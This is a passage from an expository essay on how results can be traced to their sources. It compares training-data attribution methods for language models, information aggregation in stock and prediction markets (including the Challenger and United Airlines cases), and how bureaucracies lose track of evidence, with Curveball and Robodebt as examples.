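Text matching can show that the phrase appears word for word in the fan fiction, but not that the model got it there. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. The model might have learned the phrase from another copy or put it together from pieces. The tool can also miss a real source that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and on passages of more than 15 tokens the tool scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a standard ranking measure.

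### Taking the data away

The obvious way to find out whether a source mattered is to retrain the model without it, but two training runs on identical data can produce different models. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) takes the right target to be the average effect of removing an example over many training runs, and notes that a single example's effect is so noisy that a stable average may require an enormous number of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to check its scores for just 50 training examples on GPT-2 small, a tiny language model by current standards.

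Removing several examples at once gives a clearer signal. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted false facts in the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. They then retrained the model without the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each planted entity. Attribution methods lowered the rate of false answers more than simpler baselines did, so at least some of the examples they picked had helped cause those answers.

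Tests that need less computation work more directly with the finished model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) measured how much the credited examples shift the probability a model gives a sentence. Randomly chosen examples shifted it least, which is reassuring, and the researchers also retrained a model from scratch to check the shortcut. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) explains that the first kind of test measures what a training example and an output have in common inside a fixed model, while retraining measures what would change if engineers removed the example and trained again. Retraining can rearrange the internal features that stay fixed in the first comparison.

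Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, best predict how removing training data would change a model. They got rid of the noise by fixing everything random about training, including the starting weights and the order of the examples, so they could ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Their method works back through the whole training run to calculate the influence function exactly, while earlier methods approximated it. For an image classifier, they removed random 1% portions of the training data, retrained, and compared the new errors with their predictions. The correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of instructions and answers, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

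This weakens Danzig's first reason for thinking that people cannot trace results, the sheer number of inputs. With the right records, engineers can predict without retraining how removing hundreds of examples will change a model. This works only if training is *smooth*, meaning that small changes to how much each example counts have orderly effects. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines are not smooth, though engineers can often find a similar routine that is. In their tests, they removed random batches of examples and predicted the size of the model's errors, which falls short of finding the few documents behind one sentence.

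Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested something closer to that. They fine-tuned a language model with four billion weights on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. They then measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. A method called TRAK found about 90% when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. With the same change, the method that Grosse and colleagues had used fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test questions reduced TRAK's share almost to zero.

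The most reliable standard method was BM25, an old search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query. It did well because the invented names were distinctive. On this test, looking for resemblance found causes better than most of the methods designed to find them.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to a factor in the usual gradient, 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. Once the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the words that state the fact hardly count. (The nudges in the greenhouse shrink for a similar reason, since the better the model already fits, the less there is to correct.) Averaging over a whole document then dilutes what is left. When Yu and colleagues dropped the factor and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring words or word pieces, one simple method went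 from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. Dropping the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times on a separate test that involved retraining.

Better mathematical methods can find all 50 documents, but they can't measure how much each one contributed. If any one of the 50 would have been enough to teach the fact, removing one changes nothing, so each document's credit should be zero. But removing all 50 eliminates the answer, so their credits should add up to the whole effect. No set of 50 credits can meet both conditions, because 50 zeros add up to zero.

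## How a market turns scattered information into a price

A stock exchange records the time, size and price of every trade, but not the reason for it. One person sells because she has studied the company's accounts and another to pay for a new roof, and the two sales push the price down in the same way. Nobody can rerun the day's trading without one of the sellers to see how the price would have changed, the way engineers can retrain a neural network without one of its examples.

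### Hayek's tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of the knowledge he had in mind is ordinary, such as the fact that a machine is idle or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. People on the spot know such things, often only for a short while. They can't pass them to a planning office as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. But these people know little about the rest of the economy, so they need some way to fit their plans to everyone else's.

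In Hayek's account, prices let people respond to changes they know nothing about. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. The few people who know about the change firsthand bid for the available tin, and its price rises. A canning firm that has heard nothing about the change sees that tin costs more and moves some of its production to glass. Glass then becomes more expensive, and firms that use glass start using less of it too. Soon thousands of people are using less tin, and perhaps only a handful know why.

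Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause of a tin shortage makes no difference to the people who use tin. Whether demand rose or supply fell, a canning firm should use less. The firm can't explain the price, but it understands what to do about it. For Hayek, not having to learn the cause saves the firm time that it could spend on canning. He never suggested that the cause is impossible to discover.

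He supported this with an argument and an imagined case, and he granted that the adjustments are probably never perfect. The argument is strongest for people who buy tin to use it. But someone who buys a share wants to know what it will be worth later, and the reason behind today's price can matter a great deal for judging that.

### What a price can reveal

In 1976 the economist Sanford Grossman modeled the idea mathematically for a stock market. In his model, a share will pay an amount that nobody yet knows. All the traders start from the same rough estimate, then each receives a private signal equal to the true amount plus a random error. The errors are independent and have the same typical size. Traders dislike risk, but they buy more shares the further their expectation lies above the price. The price settles where the traders together want exactly the number of shares that exist.

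Suppose three traders all start with an estimate of 10 for a share's value, then receive signals of 8, 10 and 12. If we ignore interest and any discount for risk, the price is 10. Signals of 5, 10 and 15 would also give a price of 10. The price summarizes what the three traders jointly know about the share's value, but nobody can tell from the price alone who had the high signal or how high it was.

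The starting estimate happened to equal the average signal in that example. The general formula, which Liu (2024), in *Grossman (1976) Notes*, derives step by step, is (still without interest)

price = (1 − k) · starting estimate + k · average signal − discount for risk

The number k lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when there are more traders or when their signals are more accurate. If the payoff has a variance of 1, the errors have a variance of 3 and there are three traders, k is 1/(1 + 3/3), or one half. Signals that average 12 would then give a price of 11, before the discount. So the price need not equal the average signal, but it reveals the average in the sense that a trader who knows the formula can calculate 12 from 11.

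The trader whose signal was 8 can work out from the price that the average signal was 10. That average already includes her 8 and is a better guide than any single signal, so she no longer needs her own. The same is true of the other two traders. If all three dislike risk equally, they will want the same number of shares, whatever their signals were. The model doesn't explain how the signals get into the price if nobody trades on them, because it describes a price at which everyone is content to stop trading and leaves out the trading that would get them there.

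Someone who knows the formula, which nobody does in a real market, can also say what the price would have been with different signals. If any one of the three signals had been 3 higher, the average would have been 1 higher and the price half a point higher. As with the secret ballot, this answer doesn't depend on knowing whose signal was whose, so the result is fairly comprehensible even though nobody can trace it.

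The price doesn't show who the traders are or how much their signals differ. In the model this does no harm, because everyone knows how accurate the signals are and only the average matters. But an outsider who didn't know their accuracy could learn something from the spread. Signals of 5 and 15 give the same price as signals of 8 and 12, which is 10, but the wider spread suggests that the traders know less, because 5 and 15 can't both be close to the truth.

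### Why a price cannot reveal everything

Getting a signal usually costs money, because an investor has to pay analysts, visit factories or read a great many accounts. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that, when information is costly, the price can't reveal all of it. If it did, traders could do as well by looking at the price as by paying for research, so nobody would pay. But then the price would contain no information, and the first person to buy some could profit from it, so neither situation can last.

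Their way out is to let something else move the price too. In their model, part of a share's payoff, θ, can be learned for a fee, and the rest is pure luck. The number of shares on offer also varies at random, and uninformed traders cannot see it. For those traders, looking at the price is equivalent to seeing the number

w = θ − (a · s / λ) · (supply − normal supply)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk, s is the variance of the part that is luck, and λ is the fraction of traders who paid for the information. Let a and s both be 1, and let half the traders be informed. If θ is 10 and supply is one unit above normal, w is 10 − 2, or 8. If θ is 8 and supply is normal, w is also 8. An uninformed trader therefore cannot distinguish a mediocre share from a good one that somebody is dumping. If every trader were informed, w in the first case would be 9, which is closer to the truth.

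So an investor, unlike the canning firm, has to care why a price is high. The price is fair if it is high because informed people have learned something good, but if it is high because few shares happen to be on offer, the investor has a reason to wait. Grossman had made this point in his 1976 paper, writing that when prices are noisy, some traders "want very much to know why prices are, for example, unusually high" (quoted in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine).

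People go on buying information until its advantage only just covers its cost, and this determines how much the price reveals. As long as some traders buy the information and others don't,

1 − R² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here c is the cost of the information, n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of the luck, and R² is the share of the variation in θ that the price accounts for. With a and n both equal to 1 and a cost of 0.1, R² is about 0.78. If the cost falls to 0.01, R² rises to about 0.98, but it stays below 1 as long as the cost is above zero. The formula doesn't include the amount of noise in the supply. More noise makes the price less informative, but it also makes it easier to profit from information, so more traders buy it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

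A result can be hard to trace even without the many inputs that Danzig blames. Grossman and Stiglitz's model has only two, θ and the supply, and uninformed traders still can't separate them. The model's market depends on this, because people who pay for information earn their money back only if others can't read all of it in the price. A perfect tool for tracing prices to their sources would therefore remove the reason to look for the information.

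### Markets in the laboratory

Economists can't observe what real traders privately know, so they can't easily check whether a price combines that knowledge. In a laboratory, they can choose what to tell each trader. Plott and Sunder (1988) did this in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* with students, usually in groups of twelve, who traded certificates by calling out offers.

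In one version, each certificate would pay 50, 240 or 490 francs (laboratory money), with equal probability. If the true value was 50, half the traders were told "not 240" and the other half were told "not 490". Anyone with both clues would know the value, but traders could communicate only by trading.

Two theories give very different predictions. In the first, each trader uses only their own clue. A trader with "not 240" expects the average of 50 and 490, which is 270, and a trader with "not 490" expects 145. The more optimistic group buys, so the price should be about 270. In the second, traders also reason about one another. A trader with "not 50" would expect 365 and would happily pay 300. If nobody offers 300, nobody has that clue, so the value must be 50.

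| True value | Price if traders use only their own clues | Price if traders also learn from one another |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | 365 | 490 |

Plott and Sunder ran eleven markets in three series. Prices roughly matched the second theory's predictions in the series where a certificate paid every holder the same amount, and in the series where traders could buy a separate certificate for each of the three possible outcomes. In the remaining series, a single certificate paid different amounts to different people, and the price reflected very little of the information.

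The payoffs in a 1983 working paper of the same title suggest why. In one market described there, a certificate paid some traders 230, 90 or 60 francs, depending on whether the outcome was X, Y or Z. It paid others 100, 160 or 200. A trader in the first group with the clue "not Z" would value it at 179, and a trader in the second with the clue "not X" would value it at 188. An offer to buy at 175 could therefore come from either. Since no trader knew anyone else's payoffs, the others couldn't tell whether the bidder had ruled out X or Z. Plott and Sunder suspected that prices combine information well only when traders can infer the motives behind other people's offers.

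Even the successes have proved unreliable. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated the two series that had worked, with 144 students and four times as much data. They followed the original closely and used the same sequence of outcomes. The theory that traders learn from one another no longer predicted prices better than its rivals, and by one measure it did worse than the theory that traders use only their own clues. In one period, the certificate for the true outcome was worth 230 francs to the people who valued it most. Its average price was 215 francs in the original experiment and 98 in the repeat.

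The same team then tried a new design that mixed features of the old ones, and this time the information did reach the price. But *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) concludes that markets' ability to combine scattered information is "fragile" and that people should expect it only in limited circumstances. This weakens the case for believing a price merely because it came from a market. These were tiny markets of students, and a large exchange with professional traders may do better, but nobody there knows the correct price to compare with the market's.

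### The Challenger crash

At 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch. Four large companies had worked on the shuttle. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines the trading in those companies' shares minute by minute.

Dow Jones reported the news on its wire at 11:47. By 11:52 so many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it. The other three stocks kept trading, and each fell 5% to 9% at its lowest point and then recovered much of the loss.

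| Company | Part in the shuttle program | Share of sales to NASA | Share price change that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.23% | −11.86% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.86% | −2.48% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 10.95% | −3.25% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.53% | −2.14% |

In June a presidential commission concluded that seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold. The company had lost about $200 million in market value on the day of the crash, and Maloney and Mulherin estimate that the disaster eventually cost it about the same amount. (Most of their figure is $150 million of profit on a contract for which the company later stopped bidding, so the match is looser than it sounds.)

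Engineers at Morton Thiokol knew about the seals and had recommended postponing the launch, but Maloney and Mulherin could not connect any of them to the trading. They found no reported sales by company insiders that day, though the law did not require engineers and junior managers to report their trades. Everyone who sold Morton Thiokol shares between the crash and the halt avoided losses of about $114,000 in total, a small sum for such valuable information. Someone who knew that the other three companies were blameless and bought their shares as they fell would have made 0.53% by selling at the end of the day, while the Dow Jones index rose 1.13%. Floor traders may have worked out what had happened from the early selling, and the halt itself was a strong hint to everyone else. Maloney and Mulherin say they could not detect how informed traders moved the price.

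The economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), offered another explanation in *Crowds and market caps*. He argued that the crash was bound to stop shuttle flights for a long time, whoever was at fault, and that this would hurt a rocket specialist more than three big diversified companies. Quiggin said he had not read the study, which does address this point. Morton Thiokol also made salt, chemicals and airbags, and NASA accounted for less than a fifth of its sales. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that its shares should have fallen by about 4.5% if lost shuttle business had been the only concern. This answers most of Quiggin's objection, though the boosters could have accounted for a larger share of profits than of sales.

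A reader who replied to Quiggin raised a more serious problem, which is that traders picked the wrong company after the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. Shares in Alliant Techsystems, which by then owned the booster business, fell 11.66%, while Lockheed Martin fell about 3% and Boeing 1.5%. The pattern was almost the same as in 1986, but this time the investigation centred on foam from a fuel tank that a Lockheed Martin unit had made. James Surowiecki, whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* had made the Challenger case famous, agreed in the same discussion that traders had got Columbia wrong, probably by herding toward the most obvious answer.

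Perhaps traders in 1986 had real information about the seals, and traders in 2003 merely remembered 1986. Or perhaps both times people saw an explosion or a breakup and suspected the rockets first. We can't tell from the prices, because a fall of nearly 12% would look the same either way. The market was right about only one of the two accidents, which is a poor track record.

### How much of the movement news explains

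A single crash is also an unusual case, with one enormous piece of news. Economists have asked more broadly how much ordinary price movement they can explain once they know what happened.

In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) had difficulty explaining more than a third of the variance in stock returns with economic news. Major political and world events moved prices surprisingly little, and many of the largest moves came on days when the researchers could identify no major news. In *What Moves Stock Prices*, Cornell (2013) recalls Richard Roll telling the American Finance Association in 1988 that economic influences accounted for only about a third of the variation in market indices.

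Roll had already found the puzzle in 1984, in a market where price movements ought to have been especially easy to explain. More than 98% of American orange juice production took place in central Florida, so the weather in that small region should have driven the price of orange juice futures (contracts to buy or sell juice at a later date). Weather was the most common subject of news stories about oranges, but surprises in the weather explained only a small fraction of the price movement, and the other subjects explained even less.

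Some of the gap comes from crude measurement of news. In *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues used software to sort stories about companies by type and tone. After separating the relevant stories from the rest, they found a much stronger relationship between news and prices than Roll had. Counting every mention of a company as news makes news seem to matter less than it does.

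Baker, Bloom and colleagues took another approach in *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps*. They read next-day newspaper accounts of 6,200 large daily jumps in 16 national markets, and recorded what reporters said had caused each one and how clear the cause seemed. In every country, reporters attributed a larger share of upward jumps than of downward ones to news about government policy. These accounts are useful evidence of what people believed at the time. But reporters on deadline will usually find some cause for a fall, and Danzig remarks that the daily explanations of market movements tend to contradict one another.

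Danzig puts this alongside the failure of almost everyone who has tried to predict the stock market, but the two failures have different implications. If prices already reflected all available news, only fresh news could move them, and nobody can predict fresh news, so an unpredictable price could be an excellent one. Once the news is out, however, people should be able to see why the price moved, and often they can't. Either traders respond to information that researchers haven't found, or much of the movement has nothing to do with information about value.

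### Prices that can be checked

It is hard to say which, because nobody learns what a share was really worth on a given day. As Corgnet and colleagues note, the economist Eugene Fama argued that market efficiency can't be tested on its own. A researcher also needs a theory of what the right price would have been, and a bad result may be due to an error in that theory. This makes it difficult to establish a track record for a stock market like the one a barometer has.

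A *prediction market* avoids the problem because its questions get answers. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people can read a price of 70 cents as a chance of roughly 70%. The prices are *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the prices imply. Of 200 contracts that trade at 70 cents, about 140 should pay out.

The other 60 should fail, so a single upset proves little. Another reader of Quiggin's post cited the choice of host for the 2012 Olympics as evidence against the wisdom of crowds. Bettors had made Paris the odds-on favourite throughout, and London won. But if the odds gave Paris a 75% chance, it should lose about one time in four.

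Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a market that priced rain at 30 cents every day would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Useful prices must also differ between days that turn out wet and days that turn out dry. For that, somebody has to find out something about tomorrow's weather and bet on it, and by Grossman and Stiglitz's argument nobody will do that unless the winnings cover the cost. A good record on heavily traded questions is therefore weak evidence about a question on which hardly anyone has money at stake. According to Corgnet and colleagues, Hewlett-Packard, Google and other companies have run internal markets of this sort, some of which could draw only on the company's own staff.

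### A six-year-old bankruptcy

The sources of a price are sometimes perfectly clear. In December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On Sunday, September 7, 2008, the article turned up in a list of popular stories on the website of a Florida newspaper, apparently without a date that tied it to 2002. A Google program indexed it as news. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct what happened on the Monday:

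- At about 10:53 a.m., an employee of a financial information company sent a summary of the article to the Bloomberg service. United's shares stood at $11.85.
- At about 10:57 the price began to drop, and by 11:00 it was $3.00, which was 76% below Friday's close of $12.30.
- At about 11:07 the NASDAQ exchange halted trading. The price had already climbed back to around $8.
- At 11:16 Bloomberg carried United's denial.
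- At 12:30 p.m. trading resumed near $11.25, and the shares ended the day at $10.92, down 11.2%.

A careful reader could have spotted the mistake, because the article gave United's share price as 97 cents. But someone who stopped to check would have lost money to everyone who sold first. Selling was also reasonable for a trader who had read nothing and only saw the price falling, since a sudden collapse usually means that somebody knows something. Shares in four other large American airlines fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest that morning, although the article was not about them.

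The fall to $3.00 is about as easy to explain as a price movement can be, because it would not have happened without the article. But being easy to explain did not make $3.00 a credible estimate of what the company was worth.

Nobody has explained the slow recovery. By Monday afternoon traders knew that the story was false, so its effect should have vanished. Carvalho and colleagues used the overall stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil to estimate where United's share price would have been without the article. After three trading days the price was still further below that estimate than chance would normally explain, and it caught up only on the seventh trading day. They tested several possible reasons, including worries about United's borrowing in the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and found no support for any of them. Their estimate is imprecise because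 the model had explained only about 40% of the earlier variation in United's returns. Still, the false report seems to have affected the price for days, even though its source was known and it was promptly corrected.

### Are markets "purely correlative"?

One objection to Danzig's phrase is that traders often understand what drives a price, or think they do. An engineer who sold Morton Thiokol stock because cold rubber seals let hot gas escape would have been acting on a correct causal theory. The people who sold United stock also had a sound theory, that bankruptcy usually ruins shareholders, but they applied it to a false report.

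An exchange matches offers to buy with offers to sell. It can do that without a theory of airlines, as Danzig says, but it doesn't look for patterns either. In Grossman's model the price depends on an average of signals, and taking an average is different from finding a correlation. The arithmetic is the same whether people got their signals from causal theories, old habits or guesswork.

The least informed traders in a market do rely on correlation. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that uninformed traders watch prices and payoffs over a long period until they learn how the two are related. These traders then use the price as the farmer uses the barometer. But they can learn from it only because other traders have paid for information about the share itself, and the pattern would soon disappear if everyone relied on it.

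Plott and Sunder's experiment with students shows that even reading a price can take more than correlation. A trader needs a theory of why other people make offers to conclude from the absence of a 300-franc offer that a certificate is worth 50. When payoffs differed among traders, that theory stopped working and the market did too.

Danzig could reply that traders' theories never reach the person who reads the price. That is true, and it is a good reason to call prices opaque. But the opacity then comes from reducing every trader's reasons, good or bad, to an offer to buy or sell at some number. Traders who would profit from keeping their reasons private do not want to disclose more than that offer.

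## How a bureaucracy turns reports into a decision

Officials, unlike traders, usually have to write down their reasons, so someone who wants to know why an office refused a benefit can, in principle, open the file. But the people at the top of a large office seldom open files. They usually decide after reading a page or two that somebody else wrote.

Suppose a roofer named Tom applies for unemployment benefit. He has had no regular job since March, but last week he worked two days for his brother-in-law, who will pay him $300 if the customer pays. Tom explains this to the clerk, but the form has no box for money that may never arrive, so the clerk enters $300 under "casual earnings". A computer adds Tom to 412 other claimants with casual earnings. A supervisor reports that the number of such claimants has risen by 9% since last quarter. The regional manager, who has eleven more reports to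 read, concludes that people are finding work and cuts the budget for job training.

Nobody in this office lied or broke a rule. The clerk knew that Tom might never be paid, but the form had no place for that fact, so the manager counted Tom's unpaid work as a sign of recovery.

### What the file keeps

The sociologist Max Weber, whose account of bureaucracy appeared in 1922, thought that modern offices depend on written files and general rules. Files outlast the officials who write them, and because rules can be learned, one clerk can replace another and Tom should get the same treatment at any counter. Danzig quotes Weber on the official who obeys an order, "setting aside judgments either of its rationality or morality". Such obedience makes an office easier to understand in one respect, because anyone with the rulebook and the form can work out what the clerk should have done if Tom had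 earned $100. But Weber also observed that bureaucracies tend to keep their knowledge secret, so the people a file describes may never read it.

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes what happens to facts when officials put them into standard records. Scott imagines a village where each family farms certain strips of land during the growing season. After the harvest anyone may graze animals there, and every few years the village shares out the strips again. A tax office wants to know who owes tax on each plot, so its land register lists one owner per plot and leaves out the grazing rights. If courts and buyers then rely on the register, those rights may disappear from the village too. An inspector who later compares the two will find that they match, partly because the register changed the village.

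The supervisor's 9% is an example of what James March and Herbert Simon called *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can hardly check the conclusion, so they have to judge it by how much they trust the sender. March and Simon pointed out that this gives a lot of influence to whoever first turns the evidence into a conclusion. They didn't think an organization could avoid this, since nobody at the top has time to read everything.

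Uncertainty can vanish quickly this way. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a building is a laboratory and writes "laboratory". A colleague who reads this is 80% sure that a laboratory there would belong to the army, and writes "army laboratory". A third is 80% sure that an army laboratory there would make weapons, and writes "weapons laboratory". Each inference is reasonable given what the person had read. But the director reads a sentence that expresses no doubt, when the chance that all three inferences are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

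### Three reports from one informant

Summaries can also hide where the evidence came from. Suppose a minister wants to know whether a factory makes weapons. Before any reports arrive, the odds are 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Then three reports come in that say it does. Each is four times as likely to turn up if the factory makes weapons as if it doesn't, so each independent report multiplies the odds by 4:

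1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

The odds are now 16 to 1, or 94%.

But suppose all three reports repeat what one informant told three different officers. The first report still multiplies the odds by 4. Once the minister knows what the informant claims, the other two multiply the odds by 1, because the informant would have told the other officers the same story whether or not it was true. The correct odds are therefore 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

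| Who is behind the three reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent informants | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two independent informants | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One informant | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One informant who would tell this story in any case | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A summary that mentions "three reports" is accurate in all four cases. The minister can't tell which case applies without knowing who told whom.

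Losing track of sources did no harm in Grossman's model of a stock market, because every trader knew that the errors in the signals were independent. The minister doesn't know that about the reports, so losing track of their sources makes the result less credible as well as harder to understand. An intelligence service has good reasons to hide an informant's name, but it could simply give each informant a code number and print it on every report that uses their information.

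### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and could make some of them in mobile laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council on February 5, 2003, shortly before the invasion. Investigators later found no such laboratories. Two trailers suspected of being laboratories were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

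A commission appointed by President George W. Bush explained in 2005 how this happened. *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, in the Los Angeles Times, called the story of an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball the centrepiece of the commission's report. German intelligence officers questioned Curveball from early 2000 and would not let the Americans talk to him. They sent what he told them to a Pentagon service that collects information from human sources. That service forwarded it without trying to vet him, because its officials considered themselves a "conduit" and left the vetting to analysts. The analysts could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically plausible, and they thought it was.

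The agencies' wording became more confident over time:

- In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it.
- In October 2001 analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents.
- In October 2002 the agencies attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources".

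Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the laboratories, and three other people had supplied one each. The Pentagon service had declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002. It sent out a notice but didn't recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember that he was unreliable. By July they were using his report again. Another of the three took back his story in October 2003.

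This differs from the minister's three reports because four people had actually spoken. The phrase "multiple sensitive sources" was true, but readers could not tell from it that nearly everything came from one man. Analysts may also have counted some information twice. They trusted Curveball partly because other information confirmed details he gave. A CIA officer objected that he could have got some of those details from public sources, in which case the match showed only that he had read them. According to the Los Angeles Times, the commission found that he influenced assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge.

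The October 2002 assessment described Curveball as "credible". The analysts apparently meant that the equipment he described could work, which a well-informed liar could also have achieved. An ordinary reader would take the word to mean that he was reliable.

Some officials had doubts. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly took in and out of one site. Analysts set this aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief didn't know how much depended on Curveball and thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other sources. The analysts who knew how heavily the agencies relied on Curveball dismissed the doubts.

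In December the CIA officer who distrusted Curveball argued with an analyst who believed him. An assistant then drafted a note for the agency's deputy director that listed five reasons to believe Curveball and played down the objections. The commission observed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed the doubts on to Powell.

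After the invasion, analysts checked Curveball's story in Iraq. He had claimed that his office started the secret program in 1995, but his supervisors said they had fired him that year. He had also described a laboratory accident that killed 12 people in 1998, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. In March 2004 the CIA questioned him directly, and he couldn't explain the wall. The agencies then withdrew all his reports.

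Finding everything that had relied on those reports was harder. The agencies had no system for recording which finished papers drew on which sources, so withdrawing a report didn't correct the papers that used it.

Better records might not have prevented the mistake. The commission mostly blamed a strong existing belief that Iraq was hiding weapons. The analysts started well above the odds of 1 to 4 in the minister's example. Someone who starts at 4 to 1 needs only one report to reach 16 to 1, or 94%, which the minister reaches after three independent reports.

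### Many hands

The commission could not establish exactly why Powell never heard the doubts. The division chief remembered warning the deputy director and hearing something like "I hope that's not true" in reply, but the deputy director remembered no such meeting. The chief also remembered mentioning the problem to CIA director George Tenet on the phone the night before the speech, but Tenet denied it.

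In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this sort of difficulty the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson thought that two common solutions, blaming whoever was in charge and blaming the whole organization, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the result and whether they did so willingly. He later applied the problem to government failures in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014).

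Shares of blame can fail to add up to the whole, as can shares of credit for the 50 documents that taught a language model the same fact. If any one of three officials could have stopped a mistake by objecting, then the mistake depended on each one's silence, and each could be assigned all of the blame. But Thompson's approach doesn't require shares. An investigator can judge each official on what they knew and did.

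### Robodebt

Officials can make mistakes even when their methods are simple enough for anyone to follow, though the Curveball case might suggest that simplicity would help. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a very simple method to claim money from people who often owed nothing.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each two-week period. The tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. A computer compared these figures with what people had declared to the welfare department, and the department asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or only confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the two-week periods.

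Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. She truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, then under the rule she should have received $50 a fortnight instead of $500. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,850, which a 10% penalty raises to $6,435, even though she actually owes nothing.

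A yearly total doesn't show when income was earned, so averaging assumes that each person earned the same amount every fortnight. This works for someone with a steady job all year, but many people claim benefits because they don't have one.

The department had previously used such differences to decide which files its staff should review, about 20,000 a year. Under Robodebt it planned to deal with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), by late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had dealt with. The overview also reports that the government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts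 of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

Anyone who knew the averaging rule could see its flaw without examining individual cases. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the scheme's data for the royal commission, said in the ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had warned about averaging in 2017. At the time he thought, "they can't possibly have done that". Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income.

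Their advice didn't stop the scheme. The proposal that went to cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change. The royal commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, which goes beyond uncertainty absorption, where people believe the conclusion they pass on. But a reader of the proposal was in the same position as a reader of an honest summary that happened to omit something important.

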